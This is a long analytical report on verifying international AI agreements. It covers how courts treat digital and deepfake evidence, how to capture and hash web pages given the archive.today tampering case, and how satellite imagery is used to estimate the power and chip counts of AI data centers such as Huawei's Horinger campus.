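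Eleven of the twelve saw no need to change the Court's Statute or Rules for such evidence. Most thought its benefits outweighed its problems. Five valued it as a visual account made at the time of the events. Four thought it could replace some live witnesses, who they said are expensive to bring to The Hague and sometimes need relocation afterwards. Four worried about the volume of evidence. One pointed out that judges cannot view evidence across several screens in the courtroom.

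Nine of the twelve judges interviewed already knew the term "deepfake", which refers to images, audio or video made with machine learning. Two of the others first saw it in the interview paperwork. The judges did not expect lawyers to get far by suggesting that genuine footage might be fake. As one put it, "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt". The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in a 2022 decision on a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, holding that pointing to "potential" fakery in a photograph fell well short of establishing that it was fabricated.

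The judges differed on who must prove that an item is real, and when. One said that the party relying on the item must prove it. Another thought it wasteful to demand technical proof for items that the other side has not contested, and would ask for proof once doubts arise. Several relied on lawyers not to submit material they know to be fake. This does not protect the Court against a fake that the lawyer believes is real, and a verification body that receives material from rival governments could rely on such honesty even less.

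The interviews record what judges expect to do, and most of the judges had seen little evidence of this kind in trials. They may be right to be calm about deepfakes, since Hausknecht, one of the interviewers, has found that defendants in national war crimes trials challenge the relevance of such evidence much more often than its authenticity. But most of the footage in those trials was made before good video generators existed.

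### Should the Court adopt forensic standards?

Quick thinks the judges are too relaxed, and argues that the Court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. OTPLink, the online platform through which the public can send material to the prosecutor, opened in May 2023 and had received 74,803 submissions, with over 400,000 files, by October 2024. The Court's e-Court Protocol sets file formats and metadata fields for electronic evidence, but Quick finds that these help staff manage documents and do not record hashes, acquisition logs or chains of custody. He thinks the Court's flexibility made sense when evidence was scarce, but not now that it is abundant and easy to falsify.

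He proposes that whoever collects an item keep a log much like the Berkeley Protocol's, but also record the source device and always use SHA-256 for the hash. Where conditions made this impossible, the collector would document those conditions and how the item changed hands. Every file would receive a provenance score for how complete its documentation is, and the Court would also label it as an original, a documented derivative, a known edit or a platform-compressed copy. He keeps the Protocol's requirement that others be able to repeat the analysis. He says courts now tend to credit online investigations according to the reputation of the organisation behind them.

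Quick answers three objections. The first is that strict standards would shut out victims and small organisations that documented atrocities without forensic training. He replies that documentation would affect only the weight of evidence, so a phone video without metadata would remain admissible. The second is cost, which he thinks is a reason to build capacity but does not justify present practice. The third is that tools for detecting deepfakes are unreliable, so he asks investigators to record their methods and tools and not to treat any tool as infallible.

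His first answer is hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere in the article that existing law already demands more rigour, because a video with no metadata and no traceable history "is not probative in the sense Article 69(4) contemplates". Probative value is one of the factors judges consider when deciding admissibility, so if that reading is right, a judge could exclude the phone video altogether. His proposal is easier to defend as a reform than as a description of the current rules.

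Grading evidence by its documentation also carries a risk that he doesn't fully address. Opinio Juris warns of what the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse CSI effect", in which evidence gets hardly any weight unless it comes with overwhelming technical proof of its integrity. Police forces and governments can produce such proof far more easily than victims can. If a government staged a photograph and hashed it correctly, the photograph would also score high. The Al Hassan videos would probably have scored low, yet the chamber had good reasons to rely on them.

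A verification body could adopt Quick's log without adopting his scale of weight, and go on judging each item by what else supports it.

### Whether the other side can test it

Equality of arms requires that each side in a trial have a fair chance to present its case and challenge its opponent's. Digital evidence makes this harder to achieve because prosecutors usually have more staff, better software and more outside help. The organisations and phone apps that collect videos of atrocities mostly gather material for prosecutions. One judge told McDermott and colleagues that an organisation might receive 15,000 videos and pass 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would want to see the other 14,000, but the prosecutor would not have them. Two other judges replied, in effect, that defence lawyers can also search social media for material that clears their clients, but McDermott and colleagues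 doubt that the defence has the resources to do this as well as prosecutors.

Heinze reports that between September 2019 and June 2024, the judges in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial recorded more than a dozen violations of the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence. These included failures to supply the metadata that the defence needed for meaningful electronic searches. The judges responded with limited remedies, such as excluding particular exhibits or adjourning briefly. A court filing published by the ICC (2024) shows that the Ngaïssona defence objected item by item to the Facebook accounts. Under the submission approach, however, the defence had to wait for the judgment to learn which objections had persuaded the judges.

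The defence also alleged that several supposed child soldiers and the intermediaries who found them had presented false evidence, and that prosecutors had wilfully ignored the signs. In the ICC's *Decision on the Yekatom Defence Request* (2024), the judges refused to exclude the evidence, holding that only actual knowledge of a fabrication would bar the prosecution from relying on it. Heinze considers this test too narrow. In the final judgment, however, the Chamber rejected the evidence of all four alleged child soldiers, having found forged or overwritten birth certificates and stories of serving under commanders who were already dead. It then placed less trust in an aid organisation's lists of demobilised children, because staff had used the same paperwork to assess ages. Judge Chung dissented and considered the inconsistencies minor.

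Free assessment did catch the bad documents, but late, and two judges could disagree about whether the same documents mattered. Heinze fears that a "holistic" judgment of this sort can become an "evidentiary black box", in which findings on authenticity, reliability and weight are merged and the defence cannot tell which one to attack. Irving and Rewald are more hopeful. They had worried that deferring rulings would deprive investigators of guidance, but they regard the judgment's long discussion of Facebook and phone evidence as a template for later cases. The Chamber said that it had considered every item but would not necessarily discuss each one.

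In a dispute over an AI agreement, the state under inspection might instead have the advantage, because it would own the meters, access logs and purchase records while the verification body worked from outside. The ICC's presumption that call records are reliable makes sense because the phone companies were third parties with a commercial reason to keep accurate logs. If a government handed over power readings for one of its own data centers, and the verification body presumed them reliable until it could show specific irregularities, the body would need proof that only the government could supply.

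## Capturing a web page before it changes

The Internet Archive, the non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine, has estimated that the average web page survives for 100 days, according to the essay *Archiving URLs*. Pages that stay online may still change. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that news sites often rewrite published articles without telling readers, and that the changes frequently go beyond fixing typos.

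An investigator who finds a company's statement about a data center therefore needs to save it quickly. She also wants a copy saved by someone with no stake in the matter, because the other side may accuse her of altering her own. Public web archives make such copies for free, but in early 2026 Wikipedia editors found that one of the most popular archives had altered saved pages.

### The altered snapshots at archive.today

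Archive.today has saved copies of web pages on request since 2012. It has no connection with the Internet Archive, and its operator is anonymous. According to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, Wikipedia had more than 695,000 links to it on about 400,000 pages. Most were added so that readers could check a citation after the original page disappeared.

In 2023 a blogger wrote about who might be running the web archive archive.today. In January 2026 archive.today added code to the page where visitors prove they are human. The code made each visitor's browser send a request to his blog about three times a second, according to Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, the blogger's own account of the dispute. Such a flood of requests can knock a site offline. On February 7 Wikipedia editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the archive (Mitchsavl 2026, *English Wikipedia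 deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*).

On February 18, while the discussion was still open, evidence emerged that someone at archive.today had also edited saved pages. On several of them, the blogger's name had replaced an alias that the operator used. The blogger thinks the alias is the name of a real person whose only link to the site was a request to remove some content.

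*The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) examines one of these pages, a snapshot of a third party's blog post. The alias originally appeared after the words "Comment as:". Tom's Hardware reported that the swap made it look as if the blogger had written comments there. The line looks more like the label that blogging software puts beside an empty comment box to show who is logged in. If so, the edited page suggested that the blogger's account was in use when the archive saved the post.

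The operator soon changed the name back, so anyone who checked the page later would have found nothing wrong. But Megalodon, a Japanese archive, held a copy of the edited version from February 19. The copy displayed so badly that Nelson had to search the page's code to find the name. Another editor used Ghostarchive, a different archive, to save Google search results as evidence of the reversal. Nelson knows of no earlier case in which a major web archive maliciously altered its contents.

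More than 200 editors took part in the discussion, which closed on February 20 with an agreement to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. Opponents mainly argued that many pages survive nowhere else. In the comments on Mitchsavl's article, one editor argued that a single incident in an unusual feud was weak evidence about the rest of the archive. Others replied that an operator who had edited some pages to win a dispute could edit any of them.

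Nobody has shown that the tampering extended beyond the pages found in February, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they have no independent record of what most of the snapshots originally contained. An investigator whose only copy of a filing is on archive.today would likewise be unable to rule out tampering with that copy.

### What an outside archive can establish

A snapshot in a public archive is evidence that the archive's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, received certain content from a certain address on a certain date. Relying on a snapshot means trusting that the archive keeps honest records and that the website sent the crawler the same page it sent everyone else.

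Kirchner and colleagues tested the second assumption by asking eight archives to save pages they controlled. All eight archives had at least one weakness. A website can recognise an archive's crawler from its network address, or from the way it opens an encrypted connection, and send it a different page. An honest archive would then preserve something that no ordinary visitor saw. A data-center operator could show archives a page that leaves out its new AI halls while customers see one that describes them.

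Some archives, including the Wayback Machine, also keep a page's scripts, which are small programs that run in the reader's browser. A site owner can add a script that loads new material after the archive has saved the page, so a snapshot dated 2025 could display text written in 2027. Researchers at the University of Washington demonstrated a narrower attack in which the owners of certain web domains could alter other people's snapshots. The researchers changed how a 2011 copy of reuters.com appeared to every Wayback Machine user.

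Copying from one archive to another does not solve the problem, because each copy loses information. Nelson copied a 2018 tweet from the Wayback Machine to archive.today, from there to Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library lab, and then back to the Wayback Machine. The last version kept little of the original. Perma.cc also displays its 2019 copy differently now, probably because its playback software has changed rather than the stored data. A reader who sees only the display cannot easily tell whether the software was upgraded or someone tampered with the copy.

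Nelson's preferred remedy is for archives to share the underlying files so that several archives can replay the same capture, but he doubts they will. An investigator can at least keep such files herself.

### Capturing a filing, step by step

Suppose a data-center company posts a PDF filing on its website stating that one of its campuses has 310 MW in service, and an investigator suspects the company will revise the figure. She first submits the address to the Wayback Machine through Save Page Now, so that there is a copy neither she nor the company controls. Then she makes her own capture, which should contain the items the Berkeley Protocol lists.

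1. She opens the page with software that records it as a WARC file. WARC is the standard format for web archives. It stores each request that the browser sent and each response that came back, including the headers, the address and the time. The PDF is one of those responses, and the file keeps it exactly as the browser received it. A newer format, WACZ, packs WARC files together with an index and their hashes, so that other people can open the capture in an ordinary browser.

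2. She saves an image of the full page. WARC files need playback software, and the image records how the page looked on the day. It is weak evidence alone, since anyone can change the words on a page in their own browser and then take a screenshot.

3. She hashes every file with SHA-256, then hashes the list of hashes, as the Protocol's form asks.

4. She sends the hash of the list to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and digitally signs the two together. The authority never sees the filing. EU law presumes that the time is accurate if the stamp comes from a provider with "qualified" status. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so that users need not trust a single company's clock.

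5. She logs the collection data that the Protocol asks for and signs the log with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Each later entry includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can quietly remove an entry from the middle. Quick wants the ICC to require chained logs of this kind.

6. She returns at set intervals to recompute the hashes and obtain fresh timestamps before the old signatures expire or their algorithms weaken. She also revisits the live page. If the company has changed 310 to 130, she captures the new version in the same way, and the two records together document the edit.

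The log may also matter if the material reaches the ICC. PILPG reads the court's e-Court Protocol as requiring the chain of custody in chronological order, along with the source, author and recipient of each item. Quick reads the protocol as requiring less.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Suppose the investigator is dishonest and wants the filing to show a capacity of 310 MW instead of 130 MW. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

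| Time | What happens | Hash of her file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | She downloads the filing, which says 130 MW | 4be1… |
| 10:05 | She edits her copy to say 310 MW | 9d07… |
| 10:06 | She enters the hash of the edited copy in her log | 9d07… |
| 10:07 | A time-stamping authority signs that hash | 9d07… |
| Two years later | An expert recomputes the hash and finds a match | 9d07… |

The expert would be right that nobody has altered the file since 10:06. But the match doesn't show what happened at 10:05, and the signed log shows only that she vouches for the file. The timestamp shows that the file existed by 10:07, but she could have downloaded the page a year earlier.

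The encryption between her browser and the company's website does not help either. The website proves its identity to her browser at the start of the connection, but after that both sides protect the traffic with the same secret keys. She could have used those keys to fabricate the recorded traffic, so the recording cannot convince anyone who distrusts her.

Signed captures solve part of this problem. If an outside service loads the page itself and signs the resulting file, the reader can trust the service instead of the investigator. If archive.today had signed and timestamped every snapshot on the day it was made, and other people had kept the signatures, the edits would have been immediately detectable. Visitors could not easily have detected the edits themselves by hashing the pages they saw. Slides by Nelson (2019) show that archive.today's code for a saved page apparently included details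 of the visitor's own connection, so two people viewing the same snapshot would probably have obtained different hashes.

The best check is a copy held by someone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, publishes its own dated copies of the reports that US-listed companies file. If the company submitted this filing there, the investigator can compare the two copies. A match would show that the company made the claim, but not that the campus has 310 MW.

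There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash, which cryptographers call a collision. If a hash function simply added up the digits in a file, for example, "310 MW" and "130 MW" would both give 4, and the company could swap one figure for the other without changing the hash. A good hash function makes collisions so hard to find that nobody can exploit them.

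Two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, no longer meet that standard. Researchers published practical collisions for MD5 in 2004. Quick cites the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, whose makers exploited MD5 to forge a digital signature. In 2017 a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, and finding one by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

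The known attacks require the attacker to create both files, and there is still no practical way to build a second file that matches an existing document's MD5 hash. The danger is therefore greatest when the party under investigation wrote the document. A company could prepare two PDFs with the same MD5 hash, publish the one that says 310 MW, and later insist that the one that says 130 MW was the original. An archive that had kept only the MD5 hash could not disprove the claim. An organisation with old MD5 records should rehash the files with SHA-256 now and have the new hashes timestamped.

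### Pages that resist capture

Many pages load their content only when someone scrolls, clicks or plays a video, so a simple crawler may save an empty frame. Tools that record a real browser session work better, because the investigator can open the comments and scroll to the end. She should then replay the capture offline to check that nothing is missing.

To capture a page behind a login, the investigator can use an account created for the work, where the law and the site's rules allow it, and record the account's name in the log. But the WARC file may contain the cookies that kept her logged in, and anyone who received the file might be able to use them to enter the account. She should keep the original sealed, share a redacted copy, and hash both.

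Websites also tailor pages to the visitor's language, location and history. Two captures made from different accounts or countries will show which parts vary. If a company's Chinese page lists a campus and its English page does not, the investigator needs to capture both.

Some sites block public archives entirely. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* (Lozo, 2026) cites a Wired count of 23 news organisations that block the Wayback Machine because they fear AI companies will use it to obtain training data. Techdirt, drawing on research by Nieman Lab, reported that about 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access by June 2026. This could particularly hurt investigators of data centers, since local papers tend to be the first to report disputes over land, water and power lines.

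Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude pages it has already saved, so a missing snapshot is poor evidence that a page never existed. Archiveteam's volunteer-maintained *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* is one place to check for such exclusions.

Archives can also fail. In October 2024 an attack took the Internet Archive offline, and much of it was still unavailable when CJR's *The organization that safeguards the internet's history is under attack* (2024) appeared. WebCite, an archive that scholars used for citations, was unreachable for about twenty months from October 2021 and no longer accepts new pages. Archives can still preserve a site that closes, but only if they copy it while it is online. When the online magazine Salon announced in November 2026 that it was closing, the Wayback Machine already held more than 250,000 of its articles, according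 to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026).

### Tools by function

No single tool covers every step. The table gives examples for each job.

| Job | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Create a public copy outside the investigator's control | Save Page Now, Perma.cc, Megalodon | Websites can block or deceive the crawler |
| Record a complete browser session | ArchiveWeb.page, Browsertrix | The file may contain login details |
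| Save pages automatically while researching | Hunchly | The investigator still controls the copies |
| Save social-media posts in bulk | Bellingcat's Auto Archiver | Platforms change and break the software |
| Show that a file existed by a certain time | Time-stamping authorities, OpenTimestamps | Neither shows where the file came from |
| Replay a capture | ReplayWeb.page | The display can change between versions |

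Heise names the public archive Ghostarchive as one of the safer replacements for archive.today, but Kirchner and colleagues could not identify its operator either. Perma.cc has a known operator but charges for captures after the first ten.

The Wayback Machine can also help find older versions. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how to list the saved addresses under a website and filter them by keyword or file type. An investigator could use this to look for earlier PDFs from the same company.

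### Wayback Machine captures in court

US courts accept Wayback Machine captures, but they usually want someone to explain how the captures were made. In *Novak v. Tucows* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York upheld a judge's refusal to admit printouts because no one with personal knowledge had vouched for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a hacking case, the same court approved the use of screenshots after the Internet Archive's office manager testified about how the archive works and compared the screenshots with its records.

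A different appeals court ruled similarly in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute about the terms of an online auction. It held that a judge could not take judicial notice of an archived page without testimony about it, because the accuracy of a private archive is open to reasonable question.

Litigants often do without a live witness. Since 2017 the federal rules have let a qualified person certify electronic records in writing, and the Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit on request. The affidavit states that a snapshot's date applies to the page's HTML file but not necessarily to its images, which the crawler may have saved on another day. An archived page from March could therefore show a photograph, saved in June, of a finished data hall.

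An employee of the archive can confirm only that a screenshot matches the archive's records, and cannot know whether the website sent the crawler a different version from the one other visitors saw. Someone who suspects this would have to look for other copies. Archive.today has no known operator who could sign an affidavit or appear in court, so even an unaltered snapshot would be hard to authenticate this way.

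## Locating and dating a data center from images

A good web capture preserves what a company or local government has published about a data center, but an investigator needs images of the building to check whether it matches that description. For remote sites, satellite images are usually the easiest to get. Epoch AI has published a dated record of what it saw at Huawei's Horinger campus, along with a spreadsheet of its calculations, so outsiders can follow its reasoning from a photograph of a roof to an estimate of the chips inside the building.

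### Finding the right building

Commercial satellite images come with coordinates and a capture date, so an analyst rarely has to work out either, but she still has to identify which building in the image is the data center.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Mississippi. The New York Times first alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County. In images of the county, they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. This worked because Amazon reuses its designs. An analyst looking for a company's first data center would need other evidence, such as a permit application that gives the address.

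To tell a data center from a warehouse or a factory, Epoch AI looks for three features together:

- cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row alongside the building;
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China often sits inside a building with cables coming out.

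*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, cautions that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, and that a substation next to a data hall may serve someone else.

All three features are common to data centers of any kind. The amount of cooling distinguishes AI data centers, because their racks use more power and so produce more heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a current rack of Nvidia AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly use about 10.

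The Horinger campus has both kinds of roof. Its West, South and North Zones each have nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a condensed version of Epoch AI's report on the campus, includes an image from August 18, 2026. It shows one North Zone roof with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no discernible cooling equipment. The South Zone roofs have many more units. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that builders were waiting to install more in the north. Cottier and Bye therefore left the North Zone out of their estimate of AI computing. Their inference is sensible, though they cite nobody who has confirmed it from inside the buildings.

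### Dating a picture and dating an event

Photographs posted online often have neither coordinates nor a trustworthy date. An analyst can geolocate one by comparing it with a satellite image, and date it from the shadows and the state of construction.

Suppose an undated photograph of the Horinger campus shows a building 20 metres high casting a shadow 35 metres long that points due north. The sun was therefore due south, so it was solar noon. The sun's angle above the horizon was about 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 20 divided by 35. At Horinger's latitude, roughly 40 degrees north, the noon sun reaches that angle around November 21 and again around January 21.

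The shadow does not reveal the year, but construction progress can. On Epoch AI's timeline, Building 4 was still missing several cooling towers on February 24, 2025, and was finished by May 12, 2026. If the photograph shows the building with all its towers and a crane still overhead, it must have been taken around November 21, 2025 or January 21, 2026. Analysts can also use the shadow geometry to check a satellite image's stated date when they suspect forgery.

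Events are harder to date than images, because an event usually falls between two images. Epoch AI judged that Building 4 was not running at full capacity on March 5, 2026 and was operational on May 12. The May 12 date on its timeline is when the image was taken, so the building could have become operational at any time in the preceding ten weeks.

More images would make the dates more precise. Epoch AI dates large changes, such as land clearing and new roofs, with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are free and frequent, but their pixels are ten metres wide. The fans on a cooling unit are visible only in commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Horinger entry lists seven high-resolution images for a campus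 that has been under construction for about three years.

### Five dates and four buildings

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in all three zones to October 8, 2023, apparently based on the announcement of the groundbreaking ceremony rather than an image. The later dates rely mainly on images. The table separates what was visible from Epoch AI's conclusions and its running total of IT power for the campus.

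| Building | What the images showed | What Epoch AI concluded | Campus total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Structure complete on February 24, 2025; moving fans on June 11, 2025; water vapour on March 5, 2026 | Operating by June 11, 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | Some cooling towers missing on February 24, 2025; towers present, but a crane and no vapour, on March 5, 2026; moving fans and parked cars on May 12 | Operating by May 12, 2026 | 87 MW |
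| 5 (South) | Shell under construction on February 24, 2025; nearly complete on May 12, 2026; moving fans on August 18 | Operating by August 18, 2026 | 170 MW |
| 2 (West) | Structure complete on June 7, 2026, with construction equipment still around it | Starts around December 22, 2026 | 216 MW |

Moving fans are the best of these cues. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour and leaves a coloured "ghost". These ghosts are good evidence that the cooling system was running, but weaker evidence that the servers were, because engineers also run the cooling when they test a new building.

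Water vapour over a cooling tower means that the tower is giving off heat, but the vapour is visible only in some weather. On March 5, 2026, Epoch AI saw vapour over Building 1 and none over Building 4. If the satellite photographed both at about the same time, the weather evidently allowed vapour to be seen, so its absence over Building 4 is stronger evidence that the cooling towers there were not giving off heat than it would be without Building 1 for comparison.

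Parked cars are the weakest sign that a data center is operating. Epoch AI treats the cars in front of Building 4 as evidence that it is operational. The Federation of American Scientists does not consider vehicles a significant indicator by themselves, because they show only that staff are probably on site, and construction workers also have cars.

Epoch AI had no sign that Building 2 was operating, so it based the building's December date on the local government's completion notice. Its February 2028 date for Building 6 is a longer extrapolation, for which it averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings on the campus took from the start of the shell to near full operation with the estimated 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. Construction does not always follow such averages. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center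 in Wisconsin in January 2025.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the servers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas follow:

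IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which adds somewhat to the heat from the computing equipment. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the most power the whole site can draw to the most the computing equipment can draw. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At 1.4, a site whose computing equipment can draw 100 MW would need 140 MW in total.

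Epoch AI tested the first part of the calculation at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit figure is 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, less than one percent above the estimate. The comparison covers only the cooling capacity, and estimating IT power from it still depends on the assumed overhead.

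The model can also give badly wrong estimates if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Fairwater, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that turned 60 MW into 100 MW would be much easier to miss.

For the four AI buildings at Horinger, Cottier and Bye estimate 286 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch AI compared this figure with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and of the backup generators (230 MW). Some operators install far less backup than their peak load, so generator capacity is not a firm upper limit. The three figures are based on different equipment, so miscounting the cooling towers would affect only the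 first. But all three concern what the buildings could support, and they would be the same if half the racks were empty.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimated 286 MW for four buildings but lists only 170 MW and 81,000 H100e for August 2026. The difference comes from several steps that have little to do with images:

1. Epoch AI leaves out Building 2, which had not started operating.
2. It multiplies the rest by the reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% and arrives at 170 MW.
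3. From its estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assuming four months between sale and installation, it infers that the racks hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. It converts the chips to H100e. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at around 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs contribute about 80,000 and the 910Bs the small remainder.

The two factors of about 76% are a coincidence and measure different things.

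In general, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power needed per chip, including other electronics such as processors, memory and networking. At Horinger, the power needed per chip is about 1.5 kilowatts. When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can instead calculate IT power from the number of chips. It trusts this method more but can seldom use it.

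Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is almost four times the bottom. As a plausibility check, they note that their estimate would account for 11% of all 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. This check is weak because the sales figure is another Epoch AI estimate that already went into the calculation. A stricter check would compare how much power each building adds to the total on the timeline. Building 5 adds 83 MW, almost twice as much as Building 4, though both stand in the same zone of near-identical buildings. An inspector would want to check the spreadsheet to find out why.

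Local officials have published a total that looks like an independent check on Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's campus. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that the Horinger New Area has 62 data-center projects at various stages. Official documents put the computing power already deployed there at about 150,000 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), of which 146,000 are mainly for AI. Epoch AI's figure for the campus is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 160,000 petaflops, which is more than the official total for the entire area.

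The two figures probably differ because they measure different operations. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, and a typical AI chip performs about half as many 16-bit ones. If the official total is in 16-bit operations, Huawei's campus would have about 80,000 petaflops, or a little over half of the area's AI computing. That is plausible, but the report does not specify which number format it uses. A verification body that did not check the format might wrongly accuse the local government of hiding capacity.

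### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of its reference values. The model's errors on new cases are probably larger, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, which reduced the largest error. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI had true figures for cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's predictions were almost exactly right in both.

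Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Product specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI has not seen any that large in practice.

Applying a factor of 1.4 in either direction to the 286 MW estimate for Horinger gives a range of about 204 to 400 MW, and about one time in five the true figure would fall outside it. If an agreement required states to declare every campus with more than 100 MW of IT power, the images would leave little doubt that Horinger should be on the list. If the limit were 250 MW, a verification body would need other evidence.

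Several sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that Oracle and OpenAI are developing. Some are direct reports of capacity and others come from the cooling and chip models. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW, so the highest is 37% above the lowest and the sources broadly agree. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, but this was a judgement and another analyst could defend 165 MW.

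Epoch AI also has to avoid circular reporting within its own work. For example, it estimates xAI's chip holdings partly by studying xAI's data centers, so it cannot use those holdings to confirm its estimates for the same sites. It says it relies only on the independent portions of its chip ownership data.

### Testing announcements against images

Images are better at showing that a building isn't finished than at showing what is inside a finished one. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and compared images of it with announcements by the developer, Khazna, which planned 20 halls of 5 MW each.

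Khazna announced the start of construction on October 15, 2024. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before is consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed that the foundations had not been fully laid, and the study concludes that the steel could not have been finished. Because that image predates the announcement by 18 days, later images are stronger evidence. In late May and June, the builders still appeared to be laying concrete slabs, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

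The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An AI verification body would face the same ambiguity, because agreements and declarations would be full of terms such as "complete" and "operational". If the parties had not defined these terms, a government could always say it had meant something else.

Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April that the initial phase would be ready in December 2026. The images supported the later date.

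At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the dispute was about the number of gas turbines. According to the study, permits offered in 2024 allowed xAI to install 15 temporary turbines. Opponents arranged a flight to photograph the site on March 31, 2025, and the photograph showed more than 15. The study gives a count of 35 by April. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19, 2025 showed 12.

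The study calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of the permits. The photographs support the count, and counting large objects in the open is one of the best uses of images. They cannot show what the permits required or whether each turbine was running. Thermal images can help show which turbines were running, because a working turbine is hot. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to decide when a data center started operating. The study suggests trying the same from space, now that the British company SatVu has a satellite, launched in March 2026, that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

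The Memphis images also led to a correct prediction of a substation's capacity. The city's utility had marked a planned 150 MW substation on a satellite image. A third substation of about the same size later appeared, which suggested that it would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility announced that figure in May 2025.

The study's author had worked on the satellite annotations for Epoch AI's data-center directory, so it isn't an outside test of Epoch AI's methods. It reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range that wide would be consistent with many other figures.

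### Could a state hide a data center?

Some researchers doubt that satellites will be much help in policing an AI agreement. The Federation of American Scientists cites an argument from late 2024 by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips through their supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. The supply chain is easier to watch because few companies make the chips. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

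Evidence since then has weakened the case against using satellites to monitor known sites. Epoch AI can distinguish heavily cooled buildings from lightly cooled ones on a single campus and follow each as it comes into service. It has had much less success finding sites that nobody has mentioned, and its searches usually begin with a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours using satellite images to verify AI agreements, says they are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

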